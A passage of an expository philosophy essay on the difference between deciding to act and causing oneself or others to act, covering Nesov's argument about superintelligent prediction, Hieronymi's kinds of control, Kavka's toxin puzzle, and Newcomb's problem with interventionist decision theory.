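# Deciding what to do versus causing oneself or someone else to do it

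## The question and the terms it needs

In the philosophy of action and in decision theory, deciding to do something is different from causing someone to do it. People decide by weighing the reasons for and against an action and then settling on it. Anyone else who wants the action to happen has to influence the person or change their surroundings, whether by informing, paying, threatening, tricking or physically forcing them. People can also do this to themselves, as when a drinker hands over the car keys before the first glass. Philosophers dispute how significant the difference is when the outside influence is very effective. If someone controls enough of your circumstances to get whatever choice they want from you, it is not obvious whether they have decided for you or only caused you to decide as they wished.

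Mara has a job offer and must accept or refuse it by Friday. On Friday she thinks about the pay, the commute and the colleagues she would leave, then decides and gives her answer. If she suspects on Monday that she will lose her nerve by Friday, she can try to cause herself to accept, for example by resigning from her current job or promising a friend a large sum of money if she refuses. Her brother also wants her to take the job. He cannot decide for her, but he can choose what to tell her, what to offer her and what to threaten her with.

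### An exchange about who decides

*Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, a 2024 post by Vladimir Nesov on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, is about an extreme case of the question. Nesov argues that people decide what they do, even though everything they do obeys physical law. He holds that this would still be true if a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, arranged the whole world around a person and predicted the person's choices better than the person could. The AI would be a better simulator of the person, but it would still be "not possible for something that is not you to make decisions that are yours". He compares the case with a compiler, the software that turns a human-readable program into instructions for a processor. The meaning of the original program still determines what the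 processor does, even after the original is deleted. The argument assumes that the person is still there to decide, and Nesov treats force or manipulation that turns someone into something else as a violation of that assumption.

One commenter asked how deciding your own behaviour differs from deciding on an intervention that will cause the behaviour the intervener has chosen. In Mara's case, her brother works out which letter will make her accept and posts it. The commenter wants to know what he has failed to decide.

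Another commenter argued that if people can predict how an outcome depends on certain inputs, work back from the outcome they want to the inputs that would produce it, and choose those inputs, then they can determine the outcome, within the limits of what the inputs can accomplish. People who put a kettle on a gas stove say that they boil the water, though they do not know everything that happens inside the kettle and do not direct each step of the heat exchange. The commenter thought it would be silly to deny that they control the result. Any remaining disagreement is about how to describe the mechanism.

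A more conciliatory reader granted that the person still formally decides, but doubted that saying so was useful. If someone else always succeeds in controlling the context in which you choose, the proximate cause of your action is still in you but the ultimate cause is not. You still pursue your own goals, but in practice your choices serve someone else's.

Nesov maintained that a superintelligence can help people carry out their decisions, but cannot replace their deciding as the way to find out what those decisions are. Part of the disagreement between him and his critics comes from the word "determine". In one reply Nesov pairs it with "decide" and contrasts both with "predict". In another he says his point holds however precisely a superintelligence can predict and determine outcomes in the physical world. The commenter who used the kettle example means control over the result. In that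 sense, Nesov can grant that the brother determines what Mara does while denying that the brother decides it. The commenter will then ask what the denial adds. Unlike water before it boils, Mara deliberates before she accepts the job, and the two sides disagree about whether that matters once the brother can foresee the outcome of her deliberation.

### Agents, actions and decisions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. In a broad sense, this includes nearly everything, since any two things in causal contact act on one another. Philosophers usually mean a being that can act intentionally. On the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. This conception also allows for unintended actions. If you turn on the light and this alerts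 a burglar, alerting the burglar is one of your actions because it results from something you did intentionally. Critics of the standard theory reply that some simple organisms act without having beliefs or intentions. They may be right about agency in general, but a decision needs an agent who can take one thing to count for or against another.

Not every movement of an agent's body is an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* discusses a question of Ludwig Wittgenstein's: what is left over if you subtract the fact that your arm goes up from the fact that you raise your arm? Something must be, because a tickled sleeper's arm may go up without the sleeper raising it. Being caused by the agent's beliefs and desires is not enough to make a movement an action, as Donald Davidson saw even though he favored a causal account. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the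 weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, yet he never chose to let go. Later philosophers have tried to repair the account, for instance by requiring that the desire or intention keep guiding the movement while it happens.

An outside party is anyone who chooses interventions on an agent without being that agent. The climber case matters for what an outside party can do. Mara's brother, for example, could tell her something so alarming that her hand jerks and sends the acceptance she had drafted. He would have caused the acceptance to be sent through his effect on her mind, but he would not have gotten her to accept.

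Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, reports that many philosophers take a decision to be a momentary intentional act of forming an intention. Alfred Mele, whose wording Shepherd quotes, separates this act from the deliberation before it, so Mara may deliberate from Monday to Friday and decide in an instant. Coffman, in *Blameworthiness, Willings, and Practical Decisions*, adds that a practical decision resolves a felt unsettledness about what to do. On this account, if Mara had never been in doubt, she would intend to accept without having decided to.

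Some philosophers deny that deciding is something we do. Galen Strawson thinks that most decisions are a kind of rational reflex, and Wayne Wu describes deciding as the automatic end of deliberation, a longer activity that the agent does control. Shepherd takes the worry behind these views seriously. When Magic Johnson makes a hook shot, his intention to make one guides his body. But on Friday morning Mara has only the intention to decide whether to take the job, which cannot guide her towards a particular answer because it does not contain one. Shepherd replies that agents control what they decide through skilled deliberation and through attention at the moment of deciding. Both sides can accept the more modest description of a decision as the agent's own settling of what to do, based on the considerations the agent takes to bear on it. If Strawson is right, this settling is less of an action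 than it seems, but Mara still settles the question on the basis of her own reasons.

### Predicting, influencing and determining

Predicting an action means forming a view, based on evidence, of what the agent will do. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes this from deciding by comparing a player who predicts that she will lose a match with one who decides to throw it. Both expect to lose. The first has considered evidence, such as her opponent's strength, and answered the question whether she will lose, which anyone could ask about anyone. The second has considered reasons for losing and answered the question whether to lose. Similarly, Mara's best friend can ask whether Mara will accept the job, but only Mara can settle whether to accept it. Being certain of what she will do does not remove the need to decide. Mara may be sure she will take the job because she trusts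 her friend's confident forecast, and still not have decided to take it.

To influence an action is to affect what the agent does or how likely they are to do it. An action is usually influenced by more than one person or thing. In a follow-up to his post, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Nesov argues that agency requires influence over one's actions, and that people do not automatically lose theirs when something else also gains influence or foresees what they will do. Mara's brother, her friend and the recruiter may all have made her more likely to accept, but she may still have had the most influence on whether she did.

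Determining an action is stronger than influencing it, because it settles which action results. Predicting, influencing and determining an action don't always occur together. A friend abroad who foresees Mara's answer and says nothing predicts it without influencing it. If her brother gives her a clumsy pep talk and can't tell which way it has pushed her, he influences her answer without predicting it. A stranger's remark on the Friday train might even determine what she does, in the thin sense that she would otherwise have done the opposite, though the stranger neither foresaw nor wanted any particular result.

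The commenter's recipe shows how somebody could get from predicting to determining on purpose. Suppose the brother knows that Mara will accept if he writes to her about the pay, and will refuse if he writes about the travelling or does not write at all. So far he has only a prediction for each thing he might do. He then starts from the answer he wants, looks for a letter that leads to it, and posts the letter about the pay. If no letter he could write would lead her to accept, this method fails, which is why the commenter added the proviso about limits. The predictions also assume that nothing unexpected happens that week. A former colleague may ring Mara on Thursday with bad news about the firm, and a letter that would otherwise have worked then fails. To guarantee her acceptance, the brother would need a letter that works whatever else happens.

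### Three places to intervene

An outside party can act on an agent's inputs, on the process by which the agent decides, or directly on the agent's behaviour. The brother's letter acts on the inputs, because it changes what Mara has to consider but leaves her to decide what to make of it. A drug that makes her reckless for a day acts on the process, so that the same letter, salary and commute lead her to a different answer. If her brother grips her hand and moves it until the pen ticks the box marked "accept", he acts on the behaviour, and Mara has not accepted the job even though the box is ticked.

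Franz Dietrich and Christian List's model of choice, which Shepherd describes, helps to distinguish inputs from process. They represent what an agent is disposed to choose as a function from the available options to a choice. The function comes from the agent's order of preference, which depends on which reasons currently motivate the agent and how the agent weighs combinations of them. A letter that mentions the pension may add a motivating reason, while the drug changes how Mara weighs her reasons. The model also allows deliberation to change which reasons motivate an agent, so Mara's choice depends partly on what she does with her inputs. Some interventions will be hard to classify, because a letter frightening enough to stop her thinking clearly would also interfere with the process, as the drug does.

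Hieronymi has a case that separates process from behaviour more cleanly. Neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and plan to send you for a walk at lunchtime. Hieronymi points out that to make you walk intentionally, by controlling your mind and not just your legs, they have to make you decide to walk. Knowing their plan will not get you moving. An intervention on the process therefore still involves a decision, however it came about, while an intervention on the behaviour need not.

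Computer scientists make similar distinctions using diagrams. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) uses networks of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects and some variables are agents' decisions. Each decision has a decision rule, which gives the probability of every available action for every piece of information the agent might have. A surgical intervention sets the action itself to a value and cuts it off from its usual causes, as the fist around Mara's hand does. Other interventions replace the rule, as the drug does, or keep the rule and change an earlier variable that the agent observes, as the letter does.

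It also matters whether the agent knows about the intervention before choosing a decision rule. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes interventions that come before agents choose their decision rules, which the agents may take into account, from those that come afterwards. In an example from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond and colleagues, 2023), somebody forces a worker to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system computes its rule for treating graduates without that information. It then applies the rule to the worker, who did not choose to get a degree. If the system had received the information first, it could have adopted a different rule. Similarly, if Mara learns beforehand that her brother picks the facts in his letter to steer her, she may decide to discount whatever he sends, and his list of letters and answers will then be out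 of date.

### Expected utility

Decision theorists have a standard way to describe what a reasonable agent does with inputs like these. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. The utility of an outcome measures how far the agent prefers it to the alternatives, and the weights are the probabilities that the act will lead to each outcome. In symbols, for an act A with possible outcomes o,

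EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × u(o).

The theory's advice is to choose the act for which this number is highest.

Suppose Mara gives a utility of 80 to a new job that goes well, 20 to one that goes badly, and 50 to staying where she is. She thinks the chance of the job going well is 0.6. Accepting then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56, and refusing has 50, so she should accept. If a letter about the firm's troubles lowers her estimate to 0.4, accepting falls to 44 and she should refuse. The two options are equal when the chance is 0.5. Her brother can therefore change what it is reasonable for her to do by changing what she believes. An offer or a threat changes the value of the outcomes instead, and the fist around her hand changes neither her beliefs nor those values.

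The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality", that is, of how to choose well given what one wants. Its known difficulties include goods that are hard to compare, probabilities that nobody can state precisely, and people who dislike risk more than the averaging allows. It is also a theory of what agents ought to choose, which is not always what they do choose. The brother who has worked out that 56 is more than 50 has a reason to expect Mara to accept. On Friday she may do the same sum and agree with every figure, but she will still have to give her answer.

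## Making up one's mind versus managing it

On Thursday evening Mara still has not answered, and she can ask "What am I going to do?" in two senses. She might be asking whether to take the job, and think about the pay, the commute and the colleagues. Or she might be trying to predict what she will do, and consider that she has backed out of two earlier moves and that her friends expect her to stay. Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, which summarises his book on self-knowledge, calls the first a deliberative question and the second a theoretical one. People answer a deliberative question by coming to a decision, and a theoretical question about their own minds by discovering something that was already the case. Moran's example of a theoretical question is "What is it that I was about to do?", which someone might ask after walking into a room and forgetting why.

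The two stances also differ in what a person looks at. If somebody asks whether you believe it will rain, you will probably look at the sky and not at your own recent behaviour. Moran describes the question "Do I believe that P?" as transparent to the question "Is P true?" when a person answers the first in the same way as the second, and he calls such an answer an avowal. This is a strange way to find out what you believe, because the weather and your opinion of it are different things. Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, explains that it is legitimate only where the person's reasons determine what the person believes. Similarly, Mara can say what she intends by considering whether to accept, provided that her conclusion settles what she intends.

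Moran uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler's history is good evidence that he will play again tonight. If he only predicts whether he will play, he avoids deciding whether to. But if he simply declares that he is free to stop, he ignores facts about himself that any friend would mention. Moran thinks that to someone who takes either point of view, the demands of the other look like an evasion.

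### Settling a question and acting on a mind

In *Controlling Attitudes*, Hieronymi (2004) distinguishes two kinds of control people have over their beliefs and intentions. She starts from the idea that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. For example, the fact that the butler wanted revenge bears on whether he is guilty. If you conclude from the evidence that he is, you thereby believe it, without having to do anything more. Likewise, if Mara answers yes to the question of whether to accept, she thereby intends to accept. Hieronymi calls this evaluative control. It doesn't guarantee that you will act as you intend, since your arm can go numb just after you decide to raise it.

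Managerial control is the kind people have over cars and coffee cups, which they act on to get them into a state they want. People can manage their own minds this way too. Suppose you cannot sleep because you are worried that your friends did not get home through a storm. You want to believe that they are safe, so you ring them. If they answer, you have caused yourself to believe it. The call gives you good evidence, but Hieronymi also considers imaginary pills that would produce a belief without evidence.

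Each kind of control goes with its own kind of reason. Hieronymi imagines that your life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, but you think he is guilty and you are a terrible liar. You have an excellent reason to want to believe in his innocence, but that reason can convince you only that the belief would be useful. She calls such reasons extrinsic, because they show that an attitude would be good to have without bearing on the question that the attitude answers. Reasons that do bear on that question are constitutive. Extrinsic reasons can lead you to manage your mind, but you cannot make up your mind on the basis of them. In *Research Overview*, Hieronymi (2010) connects this with her later essay *Two Kinds of Agency*, in which a belief or an intention embodies the person's answer to a question.

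Hieronymi argues that managing one's mind differs from making it up, however quickly it is done. Preparing dinner takes many steps and is still something you simply do, and if you stand in a queue to buy milk, your reason for buying milk also explains the queuing. Hieronymi finds no such continuity in a case invented by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which the members of a community called Credam can will themselves to hold a belief because it would be good to hold it, and then forget how they came by it. Before they hold the belief, they have to answer only for whether it is worth having, but once they hold it they have to answer for whether it is true, which its usefulness does not show. Hieronymi concludes that the Credamites make themselves believe, though very quickly.

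Other people can also exercise managerial control over our attitudes. Schmitt (2011), in *Mental Agency and Attributionist (or “Real Self”) Accounts of Moral Responsibility*, points out that we can drug or persuade others as well as ourselves, whereas on Hieronymi's account we can exercise evaluative control only over our own attitudes. This gives a first answer to the commenter who asked how deciding one's behaviour differs from deciding on an intervention that will cause it. The brother who chooses a letter has answered the question of whether to send it. His reasons are reasons for getting Mara to accept, and his answer is his own intention. Mara would be in the same position if she chose a letter on Monday for herself to read on Friday.

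### The toxin puzzle

A reason to intend something is usually also a reason to do it, so it is hard to tell which kind of reason moves a person. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) devised a case that separates the two. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. The money will reach your account hours before the time for drinking, and you are then free to change your mind and not drink.

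Let M be what the million is worth to you and T what the day of illness costs you, where M is much larger than T. There are four possible outcomes:

| | You drink | You do not drink |
|---|---|---|
| You intended to at midnight | M − T | M |
| You did not intend to at midnight | −T | 0 |

In both rows you do better by T if you leave the vial alone. You would gladly drink it if you had to in order to get the million, since M − T is far more than 0. You would do better still by intending tonight to drink it and changing your mind tomorrow. Kavka argues that this is impossible or extremely difficult, though it looks easy. His argument is roughly as follows.

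1. To win, you must actually intend to drink. Telling yourself that you will, or intending to intend it, is not enough.
2. You do not intend to drink if you are already planning to change your mind.
3. When you form an intention by deciding, you form it for reasons that you take to count in favour of the act.
4. By the afternoon the money is either in your account or not, and drinking cannot alter that. The money is therefore no reason to drink, and the illness is a reason not to.
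5. You know all of this at midnight.
6. So you cannot decide at midnight to drink for the sake of the money.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Kavka defends it by arguing that if intentions were inner performances or commands to oneself, you would only need to watch the clock and perform or command at midnight. He takes them to be dispositions to act, based on what the agent values in the act or its consequences. He concludes that our reasons for action limit our intentions as our evidence limits our beliefs.

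Hieronymi adds some cases with smaller stakes. If someone in a bar offers you five dollars to intend to down a whiskey, you can decide to down it and collect. You cannot do the same if the offer is for intending to jump from a second-storey window, because five dollars is not enough to make jumping worthwhile. In the toxin case, as with the whiskey, the reward far outweighs the drawbacks of drinking, yet you still seem unable to decide to drink. She attributes this to the delay. In the bar, intending to drink is still useful for getting the money when you drink, so the reward counts in favour of drinking. In the toxin case, the intention is no longer useful by the time you would have to drink.

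The philosopher John Broome showed an awkward consequence of this explanation by replacing the toxin with a glass of water. By noon tomorrow you will have no more reason to drink the water than you had to drink the toxin, so intending to drink it should also be hard. Yet most people feel sure they could intend to. Hieronymi suggests that a person might decide on a whim to drink the water, but admits that she becomes less confident when she asks whether a whim formed tonight would last until noon.

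The six steps do not rule out taking a pill that produces the intention. The million is a reason to swallow the pill, so you can decide to swallow it in the ordinary way. The scanner would find the intention at midnight, but you would have no good answer if asked why you were going to drink the toxin. You might notice this the next morning and drop the plan, but you would already have the million. Kavka's contract forbids hypnotists and deliberate forgetting for this reason. It also forbids arrangements such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you do not drink. Hypnosis would implant the intention, whereas the hitman would give you a reason to drink, so you could form the intention by deciding.

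### Gauthier's reply

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that a rational agent could form the intention without any such device and would then drink. He objected to the fourth step because he thought an agent should assess a whole course of action, which here includes both intending and drinking. Intending and then not drinking would be worth M, but nobody can adopt it as a plan, since a person who plans not to drink does not intend to drink. That leaves intending and drinking, worth M − T, or not intending, worth 0. In the afternoon the agent asks whether carrying out the plan leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. It does, so she drinks.

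But by the afternoon she has the money, so the outcome worth 0 is no longer available and her choice is between M − T and M. Gauthier needs to explain why she should compare drinking with something she can no longer have. His supporters can answer that people who make only the afternoon's comparison never get the million. This raises the wider question of whether a good way of choosing makes each resulting act rational. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a formal model to find the best course of action, but he judged the resulting action to be irrational.

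Gauthier's agent decides to drink because she thinks the million counts in favour of drinking, as part of a plan worth carrying out. She does not manage herself into intending to drink. Gauthier and Hieronymi disagree about which considerations bear on whether to drink, but they can agree that an agent who forms the intention by deciding has to answer the question of whether to drink.

### Rituals, biscuits and courage

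Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that believing in God is the best bet. He advised readers who accepted this argument but still did not believe to do what believers do, such as taking holy water and having masses said, so that belief would follow. The wager gives these readers an extrinsic reason to believe, and the rituals are a means of managing themselves. Habit might wear down their doubts, or life among believers might show them evidence they had overlooked. If the method works, they will believe that God exists, but the fact that believing was a good bet will not support that belief. Pascal seems to have understood this, because he did not tell them to decide to believe.

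Hiding the biscuits is a less clear case. A man who expects to raid the tin tomorrow puts it on top of the wardrobe tonight. He has decided to move the tin, but he has only predicted what he will do tomorrow and acted on that prediction, as his wife might have done for him. If he forgets the biscuits, the question of whether to eat one never comes up. If he remembers them, he may think about fetching the ladder and decide that a biscuit is not worth the trouble. Hiding the tin has then worked by giving him something new to take into account, as commitment devices often do, and he has still made a decision about the biscuit. He may also have resolved tonight not to eat any, since he can consistently make a resolution and doubt that it will last.

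Talking oneself into courage can be either deliberation or management. A nervous speaker who reminds herself that she knows her subject is deliberating about whether the talk will go badly, and her fear may fall as she comes to see less danger. If she instead breathes slowly and repeats "I am not afraid", she is managing the fear directly. The person in Kavka's story does something similar as midnight approaches, gritting their teeth and muttering that they will drink the toxin.

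Her words alone do not show which of these she is doing. Hieronymi describes a student who has an exam on Wednesday. The fact that today is Friday gives the student two kinds of reason to believe the exam will go well. There is plenty of time to study, which makes success more likely, and there is a weekend to enjoy, which makes the belief pleasant to have. The speaker may likewise list her strengths to find out how the talk will go, or only because the list is soothing. If she picks out the encouraging facts for their effect and leaves out the rest, she treats herself as Mara's brother treats Mara. But a confident speaker often does speak better, so the usefulness of her belief may be some evidence that it is true. Hieronymi allows that one consideration can serve as a reason of both kinds.

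### Whether deciding is a way of managing oneself

Alfred Mele's view that deciding is an intentional act of forming an intention seems to threaten the distinction between making up one's mind and managing it. If he is right, people who decide perform an act that produces an attitude in their own minds, which sounds like a very direct form of managerial control. Mele even holds that a decision is intentional partly because of an earlier intention to decide what to do.

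The earlier intention has the wrong content for deciding to count as managing one's mind. Someone who takes the toxin pill aims to produce one particular intention and can say beforehand which one it is. As Shepherd explains, following Mele, people rarely if ever intend to decide on a particular option, since by that point they could simply intend to take it. If you ask Mara why she decided to accept, she will talk about the pay and the commute, whereas the pill-taker will talk about the million dollars. Deciding can therefore be something a person does with their own mind without being a case of managing it.

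Hieronymi thinks that intending to do something simply is having settled the question whether to do it, so she does not need a separate act of deciding. In her overview, she also gives a reason not to treat every kind of control as management. If we controlled only what we first picture and then bring about, we would control our choices only by choosing them, and those further choices would need choosing in turn.

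Shepherd's own account of deliberation raises a harder problem, which is that people can't always tell whether they are deliberating or managing themselves. He notes that picturing an option can reveal features a person had not noticed, or stir up a dormant longing or disgust. Mara might picture the morning train to find out how much she minds it, or because she knows the picture will put her off and she wants to be put off. The two look the same from the outside, and she may not be sure herself which she is doing, though the distinction between deliberating and managing still holds.

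Schmitt argues that Hieronymi conflates reasoning about what is true with reasoning about what to do, and that once the two are separated, little remains of the idea that we have a special kind of control over belief. This objection damages Hieronymi's claims about belief more than her claims about intention, because one could hold that evidence produces beliefs in us and still think that Mara settles for herself whether to take the job.

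### People who need managing

In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, McGeer accepts much of Moran's account. Both reject the idea that people know their own minds best because they can observe them better than others can. Moran imagined someone with complete and perfectly reliable inner access to her own attitudes, and McGeer uses the case to show that such a person might still have no say in what those attitudes were. She would be like a telepath reading a stranger's mind, except that the attitudes she found would affect her own life.

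McGeer nevertheless thinks that Moran's ideal of a rational agent is "fundamentally unsuited for creatures like us", given how people develop morally. In her more social model, people learn to know and govern their minds because others take them at their word and hold them to it. They review and revise their attitudes, suppress some of them, and act on others selectively. When their actions don't match their words, they apologise, explain themselves or change their behaviour. If Mara tells her friends that she is going to accept, she takes on the task of making sure she does, which may include avoiding people who would talk her out of it.

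Moran had already answered a related criticism from Jane Heal and Bernard Reginster. He denies that looking at oneself from the outside is always unhealthy or irresponsible. A person with a phobia cannot make rational sense of the fear but may still take responsibility for it, in what Moran calls an external sense, by trying to steer it. He also cites Heal's example of a man who is asked to take on a burdensome task and, to judge whether he can be trusted with it, thinks back with shame to an earlier failure. Moran says that people never deliberate about most of their beliefs, and he describes the capacity to believe what one has reason to believe as "partial, fragile, and imperfect". He claims that people can sometimes reach a conclusion by weighing reasons, and that knowing their minds in this way is a standard for them to meet, though they often fall short.

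These concessions leave a smaller disagreement about whether self-management is mainly for occasions when reasoning has failed or is part of how people normally keep their minds in order. McGeer's view seems to fit ordinary life better, since even sensible people rely on lists, alarm clocks and friends who ask awkward questions. But people who manage themselves still have to decide what to do. The man in Heal's example learns from his record that he may fail again, and he weighs this with his other reasons when he considers whether to take on the task. He may conclude that he would manage it only if a friend checked on him every week, and then he has to decide whether to ask the friend.

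## Whether a decision can be modelled as an intervention

The man in Heal's example judges his reliability by his record, which will include whatever he does next. If he takes on the task, he will have some new evidence that he is braver than he feared, but it would be odd to take it on in order to get that evidence. Decision theorists disagree about cases like this, in which an act is a good sign of something the agent wants but does not cause it. One proposal to settle the disagreement is that agents should regard their own acts as interventions, cut off from their usual causes. If so, deciding to do something is a kind of intervention, and decision theory gives some support to the commenter who saw no difference between deciding one's behaviour and choosing an intervention that causes it.

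### Conditioning and intervening

A causal model consists of a graph, with arrows from causes to their effects, and probabilities for the variables in the graph. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking and lung cancer might be correlated because a gene disposes people to both. Smoking does cause cancer, but Fisher's hypothesis has a simple graph, with one arrow from the gene to smoking, another from the gene to cancer, and none from smoking to cancer.

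Suppose that half the population has the gene. Of the people who have it, 80 per cent smoke and 30 per cent get cancer, whether or not they smoke. Of the people who lack it, 20 per cent smoke and 5 per cent get cancer. If you learn that a stranger smokes, you should raise the probability that the stranger has the gene from 0.5 to 0.8. Then

P(cancer | smokes) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25.

The same reasoning gives 0.10 for a non-smoker. This reasoning, called conditioning, treats whether someone smokes as evidence about what causes smoking, and so about the other effects of that cause.

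Now suppose that somebody makes the stranger smoke, regardless of the stranger's genes. The notation do(smokes) stands for this. To work out what follows, you delete the arrow from the gene to smoking, set smoking to "yes" and leave the rest of the graph alone. The smoking is no longer a clue to the gene, whose probability stays at 0.5:

P(cancer | do(smokes)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175.

Making the stranger abstain also gives 0.175, since smoking does nothing to cause cancer in this graph.

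An axiom called the Causal Markov Condition supports the second calculation. In *The Chances of Choices*, Reuben Stern explains it as the rule that two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or they both cause something whose value is already known. An intervention on smoking is a new cause of smoking, and nothing else in the graph causes the intervention. It has none of these links with cancer, so it is not evidence of cancer.

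Medical trials use interventions in this sense. Wolfgang Schwarz's 2017 blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* imagines that people who take a substance are less likely to have a disease, perhaps only because they worry more about their health and therefore exercise more. To find out whether the substance itself helps, researchers pay one group to take it and give another group a placebo. Taking the substance is then no longer a sign that someone in the first group is health-conscious. Modellers call the payment an error term because it is a cause of taking the substance that the original graph omits, and it is independent of the causes the graph includes.

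### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which conditioning and intervening lead to different advice is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. You are offered an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000, and you may take both or only the opaque one. A very successful predictor has already forecast your choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted you would take both.

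| | She foresaw one box | She foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good the news would be that you had performed it. It weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make, then

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

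both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The theory therefore recommends taking one box. It would still do so if the predictor were much less accurate, as long as her accuracy was above 50.05 per cent.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about. Your choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so the probability that the million is there, call it p, is the same for both acts:

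one box: p × $1,000,000

both: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is. A causal decision theorist might advise you to influence the prediction if you still could, for instance by becoming a different sort of person beforehand, but the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty.

Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* explains why causal decision theorists distrust the pull that most readers feel towards the million. In its example, two boxes have identical contents. Each contains $100 if the predictor foresaw that you would take the left one, and $10 if she foresaw that you would take the right. You are certain that her prediction is accurate. Evidential decision theory therefore values the left box at $100 and the right at $10, so on this theory you should be willing to pay up to $90 to take the left. But if you could see inside the boxes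 while a friend made this choice, you would see that paying $90 for the left one wastes money, whether both contain $100 or both contain $10. Gallow thinks the temptation comes from confusing control over what you have reason to believe with control over the money. An evidentialist can answer that the friend cannot see inside and has to choose on the evidence available.

### Regarding one's own act as an intervention

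Some philosophers have tried to derive causal decision theory's verdict from the evidential formula. They argued that once you notice which way you are inclined, your choice gives you no further evidence about a prediction based on that inclination. Stern points out that this fails if the predictor also foresees whether you will follow your inclination.

In 1994 Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, proposed more generally that both sides could use the evidential formula and disagree only about which event to put into it. Evidential decision theorists condition on the act, whereas causal decision theorists condition on an intervention that brings the act about. An intervention to take one box would be independent of your disposition and so of the prediction. The probability of the million given do(one box) is therefore p. If p is 0.5, the evidential formula gives $500,000 for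 one box and $501,000 for both, so you should take both.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl also uses interventions to evaluate acts, though he does not treat do(one box) as an event on which to condition in the ordinary sense. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock (2015) extended Glymour and Meek's proposal to agents who consult crystal balls or meet time travellers.

If the proposal works, the dispute about rational choice becomes a dispute about what an agent does in choosing. People who think of themselves as intervening should take both boxes, and people who think of their choice as an effect of their character should take one. This would give deciding a clear place in a causal model. It also makes the advice depend on whether a person who makes up her mind really intervenes in the technical sense.

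### Choices without interventions, and interventions without choices

Schwarz argues that anyone with a real choice seems free to intervene on what they do only because we read "intervene" in its everyday sense. In a causal model, an intervention has to be a separate cause of the act, independent of the act's other causes in the graph, and there may be no such cause. In Newcomb's problem, a disposition to take one box or both causes your choice and also the evidence that the predictor relies on. Suppose the disposition completely determines the choice, and the predictor errs only because the evidence is imperfect. Then the choice has no error term, and do(one box) refers to nothing that could happen, but you still have to choose. Schwarz adds that robots face decisions too, and almost nobody thinks they have a free will that escapes prior causes.

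Stern describes a possible defence of the proposal. On this view, a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors in the model. The defender can admit that in Newcomb's problem you should be confident your choice is not genuine, but argue that rules for choosing apply only to genuine choices, so you should set that aside and choose as if you were intervening. You should then still take both boxes, but you would have to act on an assumption that you have good reason to think false. The defence also seems wrong about Schwarz's robot, which needs advice even though its programming settles what it will do.

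A second difficulty arises if the choice does have an error term. Suppose that random electromagnetic fluctuations in your muscles sometimes send your hand to one box or to both, whatever your disposition. The fluctuations are independent of the prediction, as interventions should be, and one that sends your hand to the opaque box alone makes do(one box) true. But you do not control the fluctuations, and they may not even respond to your beliefs and desires. If you evaluate one-boxing by conditioning on do(one box), you work out what would happen if your muscles twitched that way, and such a twitch is not your choice, just as the climber's loosening grip is not his.

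Schwarz's third objection, which he takes from Stern, applies to agents who are unsure which causal model is right. Suppose you want some outcome O, and you know that no intervention on your act would have any causal connection with O. You give a probability of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses about the chances. According to H1, the intervention I and the outcome O each have a chance of 0.9. According to H2, each has a chance of 0.1.

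1. Before you learn anything, the probability of O is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The probability of I is the same.
2. Under either hypothesis, I makes no difference to O. Given H1, the chance of O is 0.9 with or without I, and given H2 it is 0.1.
3. But H1 made I more likely than H2 did, so I is evidence for H1. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of H1 given I is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9.
4. The probability of O given I is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

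If you do not carry out the intervention, the same steps lower the probability of O to 0.18. If you follow the formula containing *do*, you will therefore carry out the intervention for the sake of an outcome that you know it cannot affect, which is the mistake causal decision theorists had hoped to avoid.

Stern gives a more everyday example. Two meteorologists forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai, and you know that one of them has the chances right. The pessimist puts both at 0.8 and the optimist puts both at 0.4. Both think the two are unrelated. If you see rain in New Orleans, you should trust the pessimist more, so the probability of bad air in Shanghai rises from 0.6 to about 0.67, but you would not make it rain in New Orleans to worsen the air in Shanghai.

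### Stern's repair and what remains of it

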